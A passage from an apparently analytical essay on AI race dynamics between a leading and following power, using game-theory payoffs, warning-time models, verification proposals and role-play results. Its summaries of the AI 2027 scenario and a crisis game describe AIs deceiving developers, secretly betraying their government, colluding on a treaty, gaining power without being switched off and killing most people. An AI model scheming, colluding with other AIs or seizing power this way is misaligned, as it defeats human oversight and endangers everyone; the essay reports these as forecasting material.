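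In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know their relative positions. Two bitter enemies without that knowledge both choose a safety level of 0.5, but a leader that knows a rival is close behind drops nearly all its precautions.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper, complicates the result about information. In its model, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut corners. Publishing progress could therefore reduce the danger in a race with a clear leader and increase it in a close one. The paper also finds that, under most assumptions, races are at least as dangerous when a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of victory. A fast takeoff probably increases that chance, since it turns a short lead in time into a large capability gap.

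Neither result shows how many months of its lead a leader can give up. The same pause erodes a leader's advantage far more in a fast takeoff. If a leader is six months ahead and stops for four months of safety work while the follower continues, its lead shrinks to two months. If capability doubles every year, the leader goes from about 1.4 times as capable as the follower to about 1.1 times. If capability doubles every month, it goes from 64 times as capable to 4 times.

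RAND has suggested that firms and countries that manage AI risks well could gain a competitive advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common. A leader that expects this has a selfish reason to be careful, which Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

### When holding back pays

Governments can also choose whether to hurry. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set up a game in which two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

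If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than a half. The table shows one country's expected payoff, using example values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.2 for x.

| Choices | Expected payoff | If c is 10 | If c is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
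| Only this country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 44 |
| Only the rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 20 |

When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. Abraham and colleagues show that this prisoner's dilemma arises whenever

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side, which is 24 here, is what a country gains by accelerating, before counting the shared cost. When c is 40, each country prefers the baseline as long as the other keeps to it, but each still accelerates if it expects the other to. A country should hold back if c multiplied by its confidence that the rival will hold back is greater than 24, so at c = 40 it has to be more than 60 percent sure.

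The countries in this game are equals, so it doesn't show what a margin does. Extending it with invented numbers shows that a wide lead can make the leader willing to hold back without making its rivals willing. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both choose the same pace, 95 percent if it alone accelerates, and 70 percent if only the follower does. Accelerating alone is then worth 4 to the leader and 16 to the follower. If the shared cost is 10, the leader would hold back if the follower did, but the follower would rather accelerate. The leader then has to accelerate too, or lose 16.

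Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect smaller gains from ordinary AI progress while they wait. If each country fixes its pace in advance, both can keep to the baseline as long as

C − F > ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) × (1 − p) / p

where C is a country's gain per round when both hold back and F is its gain when it alone accelerates. With c at 10, C has to exceed F by only about 1.6 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round. If the chance is 50 percent, C has to exceed F by 14. An agreement that works while AGI seems far away may therefore fail as it approaches.

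The countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if either cheats. The threat can keep both at the baseline if they expect many more rounds and do better by both holding back than by racing, but only if each can tell when the other has cheated.

Root's models are less hopeful about repetition, but they agree that a large shared danger makes cooperation easier.

### Reassuring rivals

A leader might also use its time in the lead to persuade rivals that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest call this strategy *restraint*. The United States would commit to not threatening the survival of other states, even if AI gave it the power to overrun them. The aim is to protect the United States from a preventive attack, so restraint doesn't depend on American goodwill towards rivals.

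Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The *power shift problem* is that a promise made today has to hold in a future where the leader is vastly stronger and a penalty that looks severe now might look trivial. The *type shift problem* is that intentions change. New officials take over, and the same officials may want different things once domination is achievable.

A leader can make a promise believable with a *costly signal*, an action that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. Spending money isn't enough here. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to any leader, and an aggressive leader expects to gain another 100 by dominating its rivals later. A peaceful leader would pay up to 50 to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive one would pay up to 150. Seeing the leader pay 40 therefore doesn't help rivals tell which kind it is.

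The leader has to stand to lose something if it breaks its word. It could put its reputation at risk by promising restraint in public. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. In the example, the loss of reputation would have to be worth more than 100 to stop an aggressive leader.

A more concrete method is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable and destroys or keeps it if the leader breaks its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To keep them, the United States would have to capture them at the same moment as it attacked, which is harder than only attacking the rival.

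The power shift problem affects escrow too. A deposit worth 3 percent of a country's annual output would be worth about 0.1 percent of it after the economy had doubled five times. The leader could keep adding to the deposit as its economy grew, but it would then be handing over more and more of what makes it powerful.

The alternative is to remove the option of domination, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. Developers could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overrun another country, or that refuse to help even if their own government orders it. Engineers could also try to build an *active shield*, a system of weapons that fire only in response to an attack.

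A reliable guarantee would settle rivals' fears, but nobody knows how to make one. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse dangerous requests reliably. Rivals would also have to inspect every known system and confirm that no others were hidden. Even an AI that obeyed its limits might help build a successor without them, or make a scientific discovery that people could turn into a weapon without its help. Limits strong enough to last through many generations of AI could also preserve a mistake in the systems' goals.

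More modest steps are available now. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their systems should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and tighten its oversight of covert action, which presidents can sometimes disclose to only a handful of its members. None would be convincing alone, and some could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might lead rivals to think such weapons are close.

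A leader can reassure its rivals much more easily if they doubt that it will ever have the power to overrun them. In the earlier ten-period example, a rival attacks if it sees more than a 24 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it to destroy other states. A rival that is certain the United States will gain this advantage therefore attacks unless it thinks restraint is at least 76 percent likely. If it sees only a 48 percent chance of the advantage, a 50 percent chance of restraint is enough to keep it from attacking.

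Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect a decisive advantage to be temporary. The leader's promise then has to hold only until they catch up. This makes a short, stable lead easier for rivals to accept than a growing one, which would require the promise to last indefinitely.

There is a good case for starting early on new laws, inspections and foreign sites for chips. A rival that watches an intelligence explosion may lose its doubts within months, and these measures would take longer than that to set up.

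### Agreement between near-equals

When neither side can count on winning, both have a reason to bargain. *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call the deal Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Under the deal described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move the chips to data centres that inspectors from both sides could audit. AI companies could keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that both countries would raise together. Kokotajlo also wants the centres that train new models to publish all their research, while customers' conversations would stay as private as they are now.

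China might accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would gain protection from an uncontrolled race but give up much of its lead, because published research would help everyone else catch up.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan fails here. The concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Anthropic's insistence on staying ahead suggests he is right about the American side. If the two countries were level, the United States would have less to give up, which is the simplest reason to think parity helps agreement.

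Parity also makes the leader's promises easier to believe. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models a leader that shares some of its discoveries if the follower stays out of the most dangerous research. If the leader offered money instead, it would stop paying once it was so far ahead that the follower could no longer threaten to race. A follower that expected this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word.

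In Stafford and Trager's model, when the rewards for being first are high, rivals avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A distant follower can't compel the leader to make a deal, and a very close one may be unwilling to stop, probably because it has a good chance of winning.

Their real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with countries that agree not to build nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build them but only nine have, though American and Soviet protection of allies also helped keep the number low. The treaty is weaker evidence about rivals nearly equal to the leader, because most of the countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons were far behind the superpowers.

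Some Americans would use a longer lead to bargain with China. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage over China. A longer lead could persuade China to negotiate, but if Stafford and Trager are right, it could also remove America's reason to honour any resulting agreement.

The main weakness of parity is that either side can get ahead by cheating. If two countries pause at the same level and one secretly resumes work for three months, it becomes only about 1.2 times as capable as the other if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Near-equals can therefore trust each other more easily if progress is slow or inspectors catch cheating quickly.

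Plan A is meant to limit what a cheater could gain. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's rough rule is that a project with a tenth of the computing power goes about a third as fast, which means one with 1.5 percent of the chips would go about a seventh as fast. But the secret project could gradually do more with the same chips as algorithms improved, so the deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

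Legal growth could also upset the balance. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years without breaking any rule about chips. The plan therefore confines the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that both countries monitor.

The deal could also make its own collapse more dangerous. If the world built 100 times as much computing power during the truce, Kokotajlo's rule implies that AI research would go about ten times as fast afterwards. A takeoff that would have lasted a year could be over in five weeks. He proposes that the two sides destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down. This would bring back the slower race, but nuclear powers would have to destroy them in the middle of a crisis, which raises all the problems of threatening sabotage.

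Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which doesn't need China's consent. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. If this worked, a rival that pulled ahead would gain less, so each side would have less reason to cheat or attack. But the leader might not have enough time to develop defences if capability doubled every month.

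Preparing a deal has some support. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing AI dialogue with China to draft guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. These steps would be useful even if the two governments never agreed to a tie.

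Verification wouldn't settle who decides when to raise the limit on capability. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's computing but has no actual decision procedures. Two countries that can fully monitor each other may still disagree about whether the next model is safe, and the one that expects to gain more from it will want to go ahead.

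Plan A could end in something close to a singleton. *Introducing Plan A* describes a handover around 2040, once researchers are very certain that the AIs share human values. Human governments would keep running day-to-day policy, but AIs would have the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons and could refuse an order to launch them. This would be a singleton if the different countries' AIs acted as one authority that no government could overrule, rather than bargaining with each other as separate powers. Both countries would then have founded it by consent.

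## The four combinations of speed and lead, worked through

Without an agreement like Plan A, rivals can stop a leader only if they recognise the danger early enough to act. A toy model with illustrative numbers shows how speed and lead affect the time they have.

### How much warning rivals get

Suppose both sides follow the same hyperbolic curve toward an asymptote, and the follower is L days behind. When the leader is t days from its asymptote, it is 1 + L/t times as capable as the follower. If a tenfold gap is decisive, the leader gains a decisive advantage L/9 days before its asymptote. The follower can respond in time only if its warning time is longer than its response time.

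The answer turns on what alarms the rival. Some governments might react to falling behind. If a rival reacts once the leader is twice as capable, which happens L days before the asymptote, then

warning time = L − L/9 = 8L/9

This *gap alarm* gives the rival 27 days if the lead is 30 days and 80 days if the lead is 90 days. A wider lead gives the rival more time, which is the opposite of what the common view predicts.

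Other governments might react to what the leader's AI can do, however far behind they are themselves. They might become alarmed when it starts doing research without people, for example. If the leader reaches that level 60 days before its asymptote, then

warning time = 60 − L/9

With this *level alarm*, a wider lead gives the rival less time. The rival has about 57 days if the lead is 30 days and only 20 if the lead is 360 days. If the lead is more than 540 days, the leader's advantage is already decisive when the alarm goes off.

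If the lead in days stays the same, faster growth shortens the warning only for a rival that relies on the level alarm. When growth is twice as fast, the leader reaches the alarming level 30 days before its asymptote instead of 60. With a 90-day lead, the level alarm's warning falls from 50 days to 20. The gap alarm still gives 80 days, because the gap depends only on the lead and the time left.

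A rival that reacts to whichever alarm comes first always has at least 53 days, and has the least time when the lead is 60 days. A cautious government that waits for both alarms has at most 53 days, and much less if the lead is very short or very long.

I think the level alarm is more realistic. With a 360-day lead, the twofold gap appears when the leader's AI has only a sixth of the capability that would alarm people, and few governments panic about being behind in a technology they don't yet fear. In 2026 OpenAI's best public model had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task on one government scale, and this caused no crisis. This supports the common view that a wide lead helps a leader consolidate quietly. But outsiders would find it hard to tell when a laboratory had crossed the alarming level, so they might get less warning than they do in the model.

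The leader has a deadline too, because it must finish whatever will make it safe from attack before the follower reaches the same level, L days later. Building also gives rivals more time to respond. If a leader with a 360-day lead needs 200 days to build interceptors, a rival that relies on the level alarm has 220 days instead of 20. A leader with a 30-day lead couldn't finish the interceptors in time.

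### The four cases compared

In the table, the leader is 30 days ahead in a close race and 360 days ahead in a wide one. In a fast takeoff, the leader reaches the alarming level 60 days before its asymptote. Growth is twelve times slower in a slow takeoff, so the leader reaches that level 720 days before its asymptote. The last column shows the leader's capability, relative to the alarming level, when it becomes ten times as capable as the follower.

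| Case | Warning from the gap alarm | Warning from the level alarm | Capability needed for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and wide | 320 days | 20 days | 1.5 times the alarming level |
| Fast and close | 27 days | 57 days | 18 times |
| Slow and wide | 320 days | 680 days | 18 times |
| Slow and close | 27 days | 717 days | 216 times |

A government that needs nine months to respond could act in time in both wide races if it relied on the gap alarm, and in both slow takeoffs if it relied on the level alarm. Neither alarm would give it enough time in a fast, close race. But the leader might never gain a decisive advantage in a close race. With a 30-day lead, the tenfold gap appears only about three days before the asymptote, while companies now take about three months to train a new model. Growth would probably level off before the gap appeared, especially in a slow race, where the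 leader would first have to reach 216 times the alarming level.

The next table adds what rivals can see and what they want.

| Case | Who can see the danger | Who wants to act | Who can act | Likeliest contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and wide | Rivals with spies inside the project | Any major power that understands it | Nuclear powers, before the takeoff or while the leader is still building | Little at first, then threats or an attack |
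| Fast and close | The leader and the runner-up | Both, and powers too far behind to catch up | Both, mostly by computer | Theft, cyberattacks and neglected safety |
| Slow and wide | Nearly everyone | Followers that expect the lead to last | Most large states, alone or together | Coalitions, refusal to supply the leader, arms build-ups |
| Slow and close | Nearly everyone | Few, unless one side starts to pull away | Most large states | Spying, subsidies and bargaining |

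**Fast and wide.** A leader in this position has the best chance of consolidating quietly, provided nobody foresaw the takeoff and the leader doesn't need to build much. If it does need to build a lot, it may face its most serious opposition near the end. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises the American government to prepare for nuclear-armed adversaries to threaten strikes, possibly nuclear ones, once they believe an American-led project is close to a decisive advantage. It recommends plans as detailed as the nuclear war plans the United States had from 1961 to 2003.

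A rival that can't catch up might also try to make its nuclear threat more certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that automated launch decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An automated system might deter the leader, but it could also start a war by mistake.

**Fast and close.** A runner-up a month behind will soon have an AI similar to the leader's, so it can judge the leader's AI from its own. A short delay would wipe out the leader's margin, which makes sabotage attractive and leaves the leader little time for safety. The two sides may still misjudge who is stronger, and both could go to war expecting to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its systems.

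When takeoff is slow and the lead is wide, followers have years to respond but may never see a good moment to attack. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold" for starting one. If he is right, a leader that is years ahead could gain a decisive advantage through many small steps, none of which seems worth fighting over. A slow takeoff also gives states time to adjust their deals as power shifts, and gives weaker states time to organise a coalition. Diplomacy may have the most opportunities in this case, although the common view barely covers it.

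When **takeoff is slow and the lead is small**, rivals are well able to resist but have the least reason to, because most of them can expect to stay in the race and nobody is close to founding a singleton. The contest looks like the existing rivalry between the United States and China, where both sides spy, subsidise their companies and compete for chips and staff. It could become much more violent if one side found a way to speed up suddenly, because the other would then have a new reason to fight and still be strong enough to do so.

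### A fast, close race in fiction

The best-known detailed story about a fast and close race is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and builds a superintelligence by December. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's latest model. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little immediate damage, because China has cut its main AI data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, but the gap is likely to grow again, because DeepCent's AI speeds up research tenfold and OpenBrain's speeds it up 25-fold.

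Each government now considers using force. Some Chinese officials want to act against Taiwan, which still makes most American AI chips. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres if China threatens America's lead. Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals, and an attack on the data centres would serve both purposes.

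OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that its newest AI is working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it while DeepCent is only two months behind. The story splits here into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's lead grows to three months, and China offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race goes on. Both countries build up AI-designed weapons until 2029, when their AIs propose a peace deal under which a single, jointly designed AI will replace them both. The deal prevents a war, but the new AI serves its predecessors' goals instead of people's, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

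In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. The safety work uses up OpenBrain's whole lead. To win it back, the government takes computing power from other American companies and gives it to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. China fears that it will never catch up and considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown, but the two governments fail to agree on anything.

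American cyberattacks, and the effort of defending against them, slow DeepCent by 25 percent and later by 40 percent. In July 2028 China's AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs negotiate a treaty, and a drone-assisted coup brings down the Chinese government around 2030. Countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is clearly under American control.

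Theft, cyberattacks and pressure on safety appear in the story, as the comparison predicts for a fast, close race. Russia, which is far behind, hints at "strategic countermeasures", so the leader's narrow margin over China doesn't reassure every rival. Both endings lead to something like a singleton without a great-power war.

The race ending also includes a quiet consolidation of power that the comparison leaves out. OpenBrain's AI gains power by being useful to the company, the army and the government, and the people who could have switched it off don't recognise the danger in time. A foreign rival might watch the company closely and still miss this.

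The scenario can't confirm its writers' theory, because they chose what happens in it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but their own expectations about speed and leads shape the whole story. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. They also thought the progress they describe for 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, OpenBrain would take almost four years, instead of nine months, to get from automated coding to superintelligence, and governments would have much more time to respond.

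The early part of the scenario has held up fairly well. It puts China six months behind in mid-2026, and most of the real evidence supports a lag of three to nine months. In the scenario, AI has doubled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026, and Cotra's reading of METR's estimate implies a two- to threefold increase at Anthropic by October. But no single American company dominates as OpenBrain does. A follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), therefore gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind.

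Domestic companies can lobby against the leader, sue it and hire away its staff, though they can't threaten it with military force. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors push for regulations to slow it down, but they fail because the company has too much support from the president by then. If the competitors had been one month behind instead of several, they might have had more influence and less reason to ask for regulation.

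### What happens in role-play games

In a game, several people make the decisions, and they can surprise the designers. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced the game that became Intelligence Rising. Players play states, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, and facilitators guide them through a race to build powerful AI. The paper argues that role-play has a good record as a forecasting tool in fields such as business and politics, and that it can help identify the most important decisions.

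Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, which often came under strain. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These results fit the view that rivals turn to theft and hacking before war, and suggest that bargaining is a normal part of a race, even if deals are fragile.

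We can't infer from these results how likely any of this is in reality. The facilitators set the rules, judge what the players' actions achieve and report what they remember as important. Players also know that nobody will die if they make a mistake. To test the four combinations properly, someone would have to run many games with the same roles, changing only the takeoff speed or the starting lead, and count the thefts, attacks and agreements.

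The AI Futures Project runs a different exercise, based on the world of *AI 2027*. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen people. One played the American president, another represented everyone who works on AI safety, and the writer played a rogue AI. With so few players, one person's temperament can determine what a superpower does.

Two variants of the exercise come closer to a controlled comparison. In one, a competent American government that feared AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was competent and feared AI, and it would accept neither a catastrophe nor American dominance. The AIs won easily, and one player attributed this to China having much less leverage than the United States. Two games are very weak evidence, but they suggest that a follower's determination may not make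 up for a leader that won't slow down.

### How a contest changes the race

Rivals' resistance can change both the speed and the lead, which the model has so far held fixed. If a theft cuts the leader's margin from 180 days to 60 in the fast takeoff, a rival that relies on the level alarm has 53 days of warning instead of 40. The leader has to reach nine times the alarming level, instead of three, to get a tenfold gap, and has only 60 days to finish building instead of 180.

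The theft therefore makes quiet consolidation harder. It may also calm the follower, which is no longer so far behind. But it gives the leader a reason to hurry and to hit back, as the United States does in *AI 2027*. One of the main lessons listed in the scenario's summary is that the theft worsens the pressure to compete by reducing America's lead time.

Sabotage usually slows growth. If it halves both sides' speed from the moment of the level alarm, every remaining step takes twice as long. A 90-day lead becomes 180 days, and the rival's warning grows from 50 days to 100. Governments have longer to negotiate, but the leader also has longer to finish its defences before the follower reaches the same level.

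Sabotage that hurts the follower more than the leader can turn a narrow lead into a wide one. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the stronger side does most of the damage. A follower working at 60 percent of its normal speed falls another two months behind every five months, even if its rival's AI improves no faster than before. China could see those attacks as an attempt to make the gap permanent, which would strengthen its motive for war.

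Fear tends to speed up growth, because governments and companies spend more, combine their computing power and skip tests. Raising OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent would make its research about 1.5 times as fast, by Kokotajlo's rough rule. If both sides sped up that much after the level alarm, the rival's 50 days of warning would shrink to about 33. The rival would have less time to find out whether its fears were justified, partly because of its own response.

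Something like this may have begun. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which cites both, finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American rush to beat China could persuade China to start racing.
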